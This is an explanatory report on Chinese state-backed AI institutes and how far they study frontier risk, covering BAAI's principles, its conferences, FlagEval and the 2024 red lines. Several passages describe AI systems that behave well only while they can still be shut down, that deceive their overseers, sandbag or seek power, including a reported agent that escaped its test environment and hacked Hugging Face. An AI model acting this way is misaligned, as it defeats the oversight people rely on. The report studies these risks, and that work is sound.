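# The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other state-backed institutes in Chinese AI safety

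## What the institutes are and what a national risk research arm would do

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), or Zhiyuan Institute, is a non-profit research institute that develops and tests large AI models and holds one of China's main annual AI conferences. It is one of several AI institutes that Chinese governments, mostly city and provincial ones, have founded or largely funded since 2017. Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou are of similar rank. The institutes mainly do research, provide computing and support Chinese industry, but senior scientists at BAAI, Peng Cheng and the Shanghai laboratory have warned of extreme risks from advanced AI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory as partners for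 foreign AI safety institutes.

A national risk research arm would be the body through which China studies the worst risks of AI, and Chinese companies would act on its findings. That is a larger role than being a sensible partner for foreigners, and the question is whether the institutes also fill it.

### The four main institutes

| Institute | Opened | Form | Founders and main funders | Head |
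|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI, Beijing | November 2018 | Non-profit institute | Science ministry and Beijing city, with universities and companies | Wang Zhongyuan (June 2026) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2020 | "New-type" research institute | Shanghai city | Zhou Bowen (July 2026) |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | March 2018 | "New-type" research institution | Guangdong province and Shenzhen city | Gao Wen (September 2026) |
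| Zhejiang Lab, Hangzhou | September 2017 | Provincial institute with partners | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba | Wang Jian (from July 2023) |

The Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government set up BAAI as the centrepiece of the Zhiyuan Action Plan, a programme for the city's AI industry, according to *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), an analysis from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences backed it, as did Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan and Xiaomi. The Beijing Municipal Government credits the launch to its own science commission and to Haidian, the district where the city's main universities are. The two accounts are compatible, since both the city and the ministry fund the academy.

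*Chinese AISI Counterparts* names Huang Tiejun as BAAI's dean and Zhang Hongjiang as its chairman, both of whom had voiced concern about extreme risks. By June 2026 the president was Wang Zhongyuan. At BAAI's conference that month, Wang presented a tool that helps doctors read heart scans (Zheng 郑, 2026, *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*), which is fairly typical of the academy's ordinary work. BAAI has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since March 2025, so exporters need a licence to send it American technology (Cheng Yu, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

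Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled the city's laboratory at the close of the 2020 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, at a ceremony where companies signed investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan (He, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). The city funds the laboratory, and the national government may too, though the evidence for that is unofficial. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, had founded SenseTime, a large computer-vision company. Tang died in late 2023, and by mid-2024 Zhou Bowen, who spent many years as a researcher at IBM, had taken over.

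Peng Cheng Laboratory is mainly a large-scale computing facility. *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, traces it to the governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen and describes how its "Cloud Brain" machines helped Huawei and Baidu train language models. Gao Wen was its director by 2019 and still held the post in September 2026, when Sun and Zheng (孙 and 郑, 2026) covered his speech on research policy in *高文院士：中国科研体系应“四路并进”*.

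Alibaba was among the founders of Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou. China Daily's *Zhejiang sets up new AI research lab* (2017) describes the lab as a joint investment by the province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba. Yicai Global's later article, *China's Zhejiang Appoints Alibaba Cloud's Founder as Director*, lists the province as sponsor and the university as co-organiser, but does not list Alibaba in either role. The lab still had a link to the company, since its new director, Wang Jian, had built Alibaba's cloud business.

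Staff figures are patchy and count different things. According to Xinhua's *Zhejiang Lab launches key intelligent computing projects* (2020), Zhejiang Lab had more than 1,500 people in October 2020. It had 2,200 employees when Wang took over. MERICS counts around 410 scientists at Peng Cheng, but only in fields designated as frontier and strategic. A copy of BAAI's Wikipedia entry, *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*, gives about 100 employees in 2023, which is weak evidence. Even if the number is right, it understates the academy's reach, because BAAI also pays scholars who keep their posts elsewhere. DigiChina counted only four people from the private sector among the first 65 experts in BAAI's scholars' programme; the rest worked at universities and research institutions.

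Four other bodies also come up often. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, founded by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, helped to organise an event at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to 光明网's *“人工智能技术及其应用进展”专题边会在巴黎举行* (2026). The host was CnAISDA, the network of existing institutions that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Institute of Automation is part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national academy under the State Council (China's cabinet), so it is closer to the central government than the city institutes are. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with state backing under the computer-vision researcher Zhu Songchun. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it pursues human-like general intelligence through what it calls "small data, big task" research rather than through ever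 larger language models. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is the only one of the eight founded to work on safety. A city bureau for the economy and information technology supervises it, according to Beijing Normal University, one of its partners.

### Between a ministry and a company

These institutes repeatedly describe themselves as "new-type research and development institutions". The science ministry's 2019 guidance describes such institutions as independent legal entities with several kinds of investor and flexible hiring, which may register as non-profits, public institutions or companies. The guidance is not specific to AI, and the ten such institutions that the city of Beijing had by the end of 2025 worked in fields that include quantum information and brain science, according to Xia (夏), in *北京基础研究投入占比达国际领先水平*. The form also helps explain why BAAI describes itself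 as a "private non-profit organization" on its page at a model-sharing site, although a ministry and a city fund it. "Private" here most likely refers to how the academy registered, and does not imply that it is independent of the state.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has tested AI products since 2018, and it runs an industry alliance through which it probably has a good deal of influence over companies, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Companies also know that CAICT's requests have the ministry behind them. BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory can issue invitations, publish and advise, but their city funding gives them no authority over companies, even local ones.

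A safety team at Alibaba or Tencent can examine a model while colleagues are still training it, and can argue for a delay when the company sets the release date. However, the team works for people who want to sell the model. A state-backed institute is free of that pressure, but it usually sees the model later and takes no part in setting the release date.

State money does not come with detailed orders from the central government either. DigiChina describes a recurring pattern in which State Council plans set a general direction and leave ministries and local governments to work out concrete steps. Scholars in BAAI's programme could also pursue any AI project except those on an unpublished list of excluded subjects. Pangyue Cheng (2025) studied how local governments act as investors, regulators and customers of AI firms, and found that as regulators they rely more on financial support than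 on commands to align firms with central goals.

Zhou Bowen describes the Shanghai laboratory as still more loosely run. In *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* (Fan and Jiang [范 and 江], 2026), he says that committees young researchers choose from among themselves help decide research directions, share out resources and judge results. His account should be treated somewhat cautiously because he was describing his own laboratory to reporters at a conference. Gao Wen's September speech gives another reason for caution. He called for the state to give leading scientists more power and cut their paperwork, which suggests that they didn't already have all the freedom they wanted.

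Governments still have real influence over the institutes. The Zhejiang provincial government announced Wang Jian's appointment. In 2020 it also gave Zhejiang Lab the task of founding one of four new provincial laboratories, as China Daily's *Zhejiang to build four major labs* (2020) reports. So officials choose the heads, supply the money, assign some large tasks and rule out some subjects, and the scientists mostly pick their own problems within those limits. A paper on runaway AI from one of these institutes therefore shows that some of its scientists cared about the subject and that nobody stopped them, but not that the central government asked for the work.

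### Frontier risk and loss of control

Frontier risk is the risk that the most capable general-purpose AI models could cause or enable severe harm, such as a large cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of control. The first two typically involve a person misusing the model. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, and the system itself is the source of the danger.

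*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2021 paper in Chinese whose authors include Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, sets out how this might happen. People may find it hard to state a goal they would really want a very capable system to pursue. A system with the goal of making people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. With a weak system the error is harmless, because someone notices it and switches the system off. A system that surpassed its makers might behave well only while they could still disable it, so its early good behaviour would be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

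The Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, points out that when the Communist Party speaks of making AI *ānquán*, it has historically meant national security and sovereign control over the technology more than the technical safety of the systems. An institute's "safety" work may therefore concern offensive text, leaks of personal data or politically forbidden content. For example, one technical standard for generative AI, from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, calls for developers to test for bias, privacy violations and banned political content. An early draft also mentioned long-term risks, including deception by AI systems and biological weapons, but the first draft of the more authoritative national version left such risks out. Work labelled "safety" counts as evidence on frontier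 risk only where it addresses the severe harms.

### Four tests

Britain created a government body for AI risk research, the AI Security Institute, which opened in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its technical staff test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, including the capacity to cause harm autonomously or escape human control. The institute also contributes to safety standards and works with governments and researchers at home and abroad.

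China could do the same job without copying that design, either through a network or by dividing the work among several institutes. But any national research arm on frontier risk would need four things, and an institute can have one of them without the others.

A national risk research arm needs a mandate. A public authority must have told the institute to study or assess frontier risk, ideally in a document that also specifies who receives the results. A director's speech or a grand title is not enough. Peng Cheng's recruitment text, in China University Jobs' *Peng Cheng Laboratory*, places it among the "national strategic science and technology forces", and the Shanghai laboratory's, in China University Jobs' *About Shanghai AI Laboratory*, claims a "national-level" position. Those phrases describe general standing in Chinese science and are not evidence of a safety mandate. CnAISDA is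 a better place to look for one, since IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, in a note from August 2025, identifies it as China's official counterpart to the foreign institutes. But the network's official role does not establish what each member has to do.

A national risk research arm would also need people, computing power and methods. Computing power is the easiest of these to see and to overrate. 人民网's *行进中国丨大设施“链”起产学研* (2026) reports that Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain III took first place in June 2026 in IO500, a world ranking of storage performance. Fast storage is useful for large-scale AI work, but the ranking does not measure whether anyone uses the machine to study dangerous models. Methods are scarcer than computing power. A test of frontier risk has to establish, for instance, whether a model can manipulate people or copy itself onto servers that its developer does not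 control, and an ordinary benchmark of rude or biased answers does not measure either.

Access means seeing models before their release. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which lets anyone with enough computing power examine the model. By then, copies have spread and it is too late to withhold the model. Earlier access can come by contract, as when the American AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, or by law. Chinese law gives it to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet censor, which must review generative AI before companies can offer it to the public. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* judges that this office would probably be the one to block a model on safety grounds, if anyone did. The regulator or a company could also give an institute access, but showing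 that this had happened would require separate evidence.

The hardest test is uptake, meaning whether companies act on what an institute finds. A company defers to an institute when it changes what it does because of the institute's finding, threshold or advice, for example by delaying a release, adding a safeguard, or dropping a planned feature. Attending a conference doesn't count as deference, and taking a test may not either. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* observes that commercial motives are probably an important reason why companies submit models to CAICT's evaluations, since a good score reassures customers. A company may also adopt a recommended measure because a regulator demanded it, or because its own engineers had already decided on it. Companies can influence institutes too. Five technology companies backed BAAI at its founding and Alibaba co-founded Zhejiang Lab, so agreement between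 an institute and a company may show only that the two talked beforehand.

Companies seldom explain such decisions in public, which makes outside observers valuable. The most important here is Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that studies AI safety in China, tests models and advises developers. It keeps databases of Chinese safety research and safety evaluations, and IAPS researchers systematically reviewed its publications for their own survey. It is also a participant, and in March 2024 it joined CAICT in a public call for examples of good practice in managing frontier risk. Its closeness to developers lets it see things that foreign analysts miss, but it also has relationships to protect when it writes about them.

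## The Beijing Academy's principles, conferences and safety research

### The Beijing AI Principles

On 25 May 2019, six months after its founding, BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles, a short ethical code for people who build, use or govern AI. Tsinghua University, Peking University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the code the same day. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting, according to the published text, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019).

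The code has fifteen principles, with seven for research and development, three for use and five for governance. Most deal with general concerns such as fairness, privacy, consent and employment. "Control Risks", a principle for developers, is closer to frontier risk. It calls for continuous efforts to make AI systems more mature, robust, reliable and controllable, so that the data, the system itself and its surroundings stay safe. This would apply equally to a delivery robot and a very capable general model, and the code does not specify how much control is enough. The last governance principle, "Long-term Planning", more specifically encourages research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and of superintelligence, which would far surpass people. It also calls for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial but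 does not describe any. Another principle calls for cooperation across regions and sectors to avoid a "malicious AI race".

This was more than most public bodies had published by then. TechNode (2019), a news site covering Chinese technology, compared the code with the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had released three days earlier. It found the OECD's text bland and credited BAAI with acknowledging the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

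The code is not binding, however. Its preamble presents the principles as an "initiative". The code sets no thresholds, deadlines or penalties, and it assigns no body to check compliance. The principle on implementation leaves the detail to later guidelines for particular fields. Under another principle, governance should match AI's stage of development so as not to hinder its proper use. A company could cite that principle against a strict rule as easily as a regulator could cite "Control Risks" in favour of one.

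It is also doubtful that the big companies signed the code themselves. TechNode names Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the endorsers, but the published text lists an industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) also mentions an industrial league that involves the three firms. The companies most likely backed the code only as members of the alliance, although the published list ends with "etc.", so it may omit some names.

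A company could endorse the code and carry on as before. The code asks developers to respect privacy, but TechNode pointed out that Alibaba brought its city-management system to Shanghai in the same month, with 1,100 facial recognition cameras. The case concerns surveillance, not frontier risk, but it is a fair example of how much a general principle leaves open to interpretation. Alibaba could have argued that the cameras respected privacy, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether they did.

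The code was not a mandate from the central government either. TechNode thought the science ministry had very likely approved the text, since the ministry backs BAAI, but the State Council neither wrote nor endorsed it. A national document also appeared within months. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) reports that Li Meng, the vice-minister of science, cited a new national committee on AI governance and its principles when he spoke at BAAI's first conference that October. A company that wanted to know what the ministries expected would have had more reason to read the national text than BAAI's.

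### The BAAI Conference

That first conference drew 1,500 people, including more than 100 leading experts from China and six other countries, according to ChinAI (2019), the researcher Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations and commentary. Sessions on ethics and governance ran alongside the technical talks. The organisers wanted an event for insiders that would also raise Beijing's academic profile, which helps explain their efforts to attract foreign guests.

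By June 2023, safety had its own forum. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened it by video link to a full auditorium, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). He called for international norms and standards, and for researchers to share technical advances in safety across borders while respecting intellectual property. He also described scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. He said he hoped for more contributions from Chinese researchers.

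Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had recently left Google, gave the closing talk. He now thought superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he had once believed. He worried most about deception, because a system that is very good at deceiving people can get them to act for it, so it doesn't need a body. He said he knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. He saw one fairly small advantage for people, that AI systems did not evolve and so may lack the competitive drives that evolution gave humans.

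Other speakers offered remedies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked companies to reconsider how they develop AI and governments to regulate it. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, argued for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. AI researchers can inspect and alter every neuron in such a network, whereas brain scientists can record only a limited number of neurons at a time.

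Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, offered a contrasting view at the conference, saying that AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence. He expected future systems to be controllable because designers would set their goals through a cost function, the score that a system tries to minimise. This is roughly where he differed from BAAI's leadership, since the 2021 paper that Huang Tiejun co-wrote treats stating the right goal as one of the hard parts of the problem.

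A vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, and a deputy mayor of Beijing, Yu Yingjie, also spoke at the opening, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. The guests included researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind, Hugging Face and Stability AI. Few events in 2023 probably put so many people from Western AI companies in front of a Chinese audience. IAPS found in October 2024 that each of the previous two conferences had included such a forum, with Russell and Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, among the foreign speakers.

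The eighth conference, on 12 and 13 June 2026, was much larger. BAAI's press release, carried by Barchart (2026), reports more than 10,000 participants on site and over five million viewers online. It lists AI safety among topics that also include world models (systems that predict how their surroundings will change), agents, robots, education and computing hardware. *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (Liu Sitong, 2026) reports 25 thematic seminars, on subjects including agents, world models, robots and AI "self-evolution".

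The two headline guests came from different fields than the risk speakers of 2023. Whitfield Diffie, a founder of modern cryptography, said in a talk on AI and security that AI could improve the testing of cryptographic systems. He predicted that by 2050 or earlier, machines would do everything and people would be unable to do without them. In a conversation with Li Chaozhuo, an AI security researcher at BAAI, Diffie was optimistic and expected people and AI to understand each other better over time. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued by video that his field would be central to autonomous systems that improve themselves.

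A panel on large models, whose members included BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, and Luo Fuli, who leads model development at the electronics company Xiaomi, also discussed self-improvement. According to the press release, the panellists agreed that self-evolving AI might spur further advances. Many researchers who worry about loss of control consider this one of the most dangerous developments, because people could find it hard to check a system that keeps changing itself. "Autonomous replication or improvement" was also one of the red lines that Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's first chairman, had signed at a scientists' meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The two positions are compatible if people approve each step of the improvement, but the press release does not mention such a condition.

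Risk did come up elsewhere, in a live podcast where Huang Tiejun discussed the opportunities and risks of releasing large numbers of autonomous agents with Wang Jian of Zhejiang Lab. But safety was much less prominent than in 2023. This is not good evidence of a change in policy, because the 2023 conference took place within months of GPT-4's release, when extreme risk was widely in the news, and the choice of headline speakers depends partly on who accepts.

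### The views of Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang

Huang Tiejun began thinking about machines that surpass people before BAAI existed. In 2015, as a professor at Peking University, he wrote an article about a "superbrain" and concluded that there was no fundamental obstacle to building one. He hoped that it would be less narrow-minded than humanity and that people might merge into its further evolution, but he admitted that it was unclear whether angels or devils would appear. This account comes from Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay that follows Huang's statements over ten years.

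By the time of the 2021 paper on AGI risk, Huang was running BAAI. The paper divides the sources of danger into models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "consciousness" that people cannot control. Logogram finds that this roughly matches earlier Western classifications but criticizes the reasoning. "Consciousness" seems in one place to mean the ability to learn efficiently from a few examples, and in another a system's tendency to evade human control. The paper also recommends evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the best, as a feasible way to give AGI human values. A paragraph later it calls this extremely difficult and turns to copying a whole human brain instead. The criticism seems fair. The paper took up the subject well before ChatGPT made it popular, but it did not provide a plan that a laboratory could carry out.

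In 2023 Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked developers to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. By mid-2025 he put more emphasis on defence. When asked whether it was a contradiction to push for both capability and safety, he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. He has also called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted that this would happen. His forecasts for AGI have stayed at around 2045, which leaves time to build defences. Someone who expected AGI in two or three years might worry more about advancing capabilities.

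Huang was BAAI's dean at the 2019 and 2023 conferences. By March 2024 he was chairman, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement from the American research group FAR.AI, although IAPS's longer survey still gave Zhang that title seven months later. Huang opened the 2026 conference as chairman of the board. He can therefore speak for the academy, as most scientists cannot for their employers, but an answer in an interview does not commit its budget. Logogram sees no sign that his wish for stronger defences has affected how BAAI divides its resources.

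Zhang Hongjiang chaired BAAI's board in 2019. In October 2023 Tsinghua AIR, a university AI research institute where he was a visiting professor, listed him as an adviser to BAAI. In September 2026 he gave an interview to the Chinese business outlet Yicai at a forum in Singapore. Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026) identifies him as an investment partner at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital and as BAAI's "founding chairman". Since Huang now chairs the board, that title is presumably honorary. Zhang spoke as an investor and a respected former head of BAAI, and his remarks do not commit the academy.

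They were nevertheless strongly worded. Two months earlier, an OpenAI agent model had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhang said that AI may therefore have crossed some of the red lines. He distinguished between harm from people who misuse a model, from models built to do damage, and from models that cause damage their makers didn't intend while carrying out a task. The last kind frightened him most, and he put the OpenAI incident in that class because nobody had designed the model to attack anyone.

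Zhang also argued that states would find AI harder to police than nuclear technology. Nuclear tests leave traces that satellites and seismographs can detect, and only a limited number of national institutions carry them out. AI models are software, and many competing companies build them. He concluded that nobody could rely on countries or companies to restrain themselves, and called for supervision across borders. He said that risks to humanity's survival should take priority over national interests. In Yicai's longer Chinese text, he adds that this is his own opinion.

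Zhang was less precise about funding than the interview's headline suggests. He recalled that a Berkeley professor had asked participants at a 2023 meeting in England what share of nuclear power research goes to safety. The reporter guessed 95 per cent, and Zhang replied that nuclear power cannot be allowed to go wrong. He gave no figure for AI, but said that present funding is far from enough and that testing for reliability and safety should get more effort than extending what models can do. However, he did not want construction to slow down, and he denied that spending on data centres was a bubble. As a technology investor, he has some reason to hold that view.

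Zhang, BAAI's founding chairman, warned that open-weight models carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones because people can easily retrain them. His warning applies to BAAI itself. The Beijing AI Principles encourage open platforms, and BAAI has released more than 200 open models, which users have downloaded over a billion times by its own count. The danger is small for weak or specialised models but grows with capability. Neither the principles nor the 2026 press release contains a rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, which BAAI would need if it shared Zhang's concern.

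### FlagEval and the academy's safety papers

BAAI's main tool for testing models is FlagEval, a platform it launched at the 2023 conference. At launch, FlagEval sorted tests by more than 30 capabilities, five kinds of task and four categories of metric. Multiplying these gives the "over 600 evaluation dimensions" in Synced's report. The platform used 22 datasets with 84,433 questions, and BAAI was still adding more. Developers could apply to have a model tested, so the platform gave BAAI no right to see anything a company wanted to withhold.

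FlagEval measures accuracy, efficiency and robustness, according to Synced. Robustness, meaning whether a model still performs well when its input changes, has some bearing on safety, because a safeguard is useless if someone can get around it by rewording a dangerous request. However, a model could score well on all three and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon, and higher accuracy might make it better at that. BAAI also said that the platform would encourage research in ethics and psychology, but the launch figures do not include a test for dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

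The FlagEval team later turned to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *FlagEval Findings Report*, Qin, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested such models on questions about text and images whose answers a computer can check automatically. The 29 contributors include Wang Zhongyuan, the academy's president. Automatic checking does not depend on a judge's taste, but it is limited as a safety test because a model can reach a right answer through misleading reasoning, which a check of the answer alone would miss. The team was aware of this issue, and in its ethics statement it hoped for later studies on risk control and on monitoring how models behave, and for fewer misleading responses. However, the main purpose of the report was to find out what reasoning models are good and bad at.

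Much less is clear about BAAI's own safety researchers. The academy had at least one AI security researcher in June 2026, when Li Chaozhuo appeared with Diffie. Two searches of a preprint server, for papers by a BAAI safety or alignment team and for that team's links with Peking University, found the FlagEval report but nothing by such a team. Two searches are far too few to rule such papers out. The academy has wider links with the university, where Huang is a professor.

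*Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring*, a paper from May 2025, shows how hard it can be to credit the right institution. Its senior authors include Yang Yaodong, a professor at Peking University and one of China's most active safety researchers. AI Safety in China (2025), Concordia AI's newsletter, summarises the paper, which deals with models that appear to share their makers' aims while reasoning towards something else. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward for a good final answer, so it may learn to produce acceptable answers by dishonest means. Yang and his co-authors have the model check its own reasoning for signs of deception as it works, and make the result part of the reward.

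To measure the effect, they built a benchmark covering five kinds of deception, including flattery, evading honest answers, and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Their method cut deceptive behaviour by 43.8 per cent, though they had designed both the method and the test. With any method of this type, a model rewarded for reporting no deception might learn to write reasoning that only looks honest.

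This is much closer to loss of control than anything in FlagEval's launch design. However, the newsletter lists the senior authors at Peking University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and does not mention BAAI. Because the academy funds scholars who keep their university posts, its money or computers may sometimes support a paper that appears under a university's name.

BAAI can also get too much credit. At the 2019 conference Huang presented Objects365, a very large collection of labelled images, as a BAAI release. Ding found from the paper that it came from Megvii, a computer-vision company, and that the paper lists BAAI as one of three sources of support. He doubted that the academy was adding much to leading technical research and suspected that its contribution was mostly publicity to impress officials, though he thought its work on ethics and safety was good.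 His doubt about the technical work looks weaker now that BAAI has published a world model in *Nature*, but his point about credit still holds.

Outside observers do not rate the academy highly for its safety research. Logogram states that it has not been a major producer of it. IAPS mentions some technical work on extreme risks but considers BAAI's promotion of international cooperation its most significant contribution. It therefore recommended BAAI as a partner only for cooperation, whereas it recommended the Shanghai laboratory for technical research as well. BAAI's June 2026 press release on its year lists research achievements in world models, neuroscience, agents and software, none of which is a safety result. The release is selective and could easily have left out small safety projects, but an institute whose main task was frontier risk would probably have included one.

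### Attention, access and conduct

The code, conferences and interviews are good evidence that people at BAAI pay attention to AI safety. A few senior people there have repeatedly discussed the dangers of very advanced AI over many years, often in front of Chinese audiences, and some began before the subject was fashionable. Logogram reasonably argues that remarks made in Chinese, on local platforms and not promoted abroad, are unlikely to be meant to impress foreigners. Some experts may still raise the subject to look far-sighted, but this is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow, and Huang's dates back to 2015.

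The conferences are also evidence of BAAI's access to senior people at AI developers. OpenAI's chief executive opened a BAAI safety forum in Beijing, and in 2026 Xiaomi's head of model development appeared on stage with BAAI's president. An institute with such contacts can introduce people to one another and pass on a warning quickly, but the guests did not have to agree to anything to speak.

Evidence of changed conduct is much thinner. In mid-2025 Huang said that OpenAI had still not released GPT-5 because of the open letter he had signed two years before. Logogram calls this implausible. OpenAI had released several major models in the meantime, including o1, its first reasoning model, and there were many signs that it was holding back the name "GPT-5" for fear that a modest improvement would disappoint. Even if Huang had been right, both OpenAI and the organisation behind the letter are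 American, so the case would not have shown that any Chinese developer listens to BAAI.

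## The scientists' dialogues in Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are small meetings at which senior scientists from China and the West write a joint statement on extreme risks from AI and present it to officials. Two of the first five took place in China with state-backed institutes as partners. BAAI was the partner for the Beijing meeting in March 2024, and Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute were the partners for the Shanghai meeting in July 2025.

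### How the dialogues work

Four professors convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. They were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Red lines were already on the agenda, and the participants wanted any system that crossed one to be shut down, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from Russell's research centre, CHAI.

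The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, organises the series. The forum began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI and had become independent by May 2025, as *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) reports. FAR.AI's chief executive sits on the forum's board in a personal capacity. Fynn Heide, one of the forum's two founders, used to research Chinese data and technology policy, according to *Fynn Heide* (2025), a profile from the Singapore conference SCAI.

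The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the dialogue series' own website (IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*). One known funder is the Packard Foundation, an American charity, which gave $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 (Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*). The initiative came from four professors, and the organisation is American. BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory joined as local partners, which shows that they were willing and well connected, but not that they set the agenda.

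Most signatories are computer scientists, but governance scholars, former officials and a few people from companies also sign. They agree on a text before they meet politicians. In Beijing, the scientists produced the statement after a day of discussion about research and regulation, and presented it to senior officials and company heads the next day. The London meeting of 2026 allowed three days for drafting and signing, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Unless a draft circulates beforehand, that leaves little time for anyone to clear the wording with an employer.

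The wording also changes as people negotiate it. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024) includes a version of the Venice statement in which research funds would eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development. The published statement has "a significant fraction" instead, presumably because some participants found a number too specific.

### The five red lines of March 2024

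The Beijing meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 and produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists five limits for AI systems. The signatories offered the list as a way for countries to coordinate and planned to extend it at later meetings.

The first red line prohibits any system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and "assistance". This includes building a different system that is at least as capable. The word "assistance" makes the rule quite demanding, because a laboratory where people approve each step but AI agents do all the work would arguably breach it.

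The rule on power seeking is the vaguest. No system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence, but the statement doesn't define "unduly". An agent that requests more computing power to finish a task might be doing its job or breaking the rule.

Under the limit on weapons, no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Testing this requires measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do with textbooks and a search engine. The limit on cyberattacks applies to attacks that a system can carry out autonomously and that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A model that only helps a hacker write code would not cross this limit, regardless of the code's quality.

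A system crosses the red line on deception if it can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four. This line protects the others because a good test result would be weak evidence of safety if the system could mislead people in this way.

The rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system is able to do, which makes them much stricter than a ban on bad behaviour. A model that could carry out a ruinous attack but always refused would still break the rule on cyberattacks. If that rule is read literally, the strongest models of 2026 were probably at or past its limit. By April of that year, participants in a later dialogue judged that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Zhang Hongjiang came to a similar view after the Hugging Face incident in July.

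The signatories proposed measures to keep systems from crossing these lines. Governments would register models and training runs above thresholds of computing power or capability, so that they could see the most advanced AI within their borders and stop dangerous models from spreading. National regulators would adopt matching rules, and a country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found its rules good enough. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

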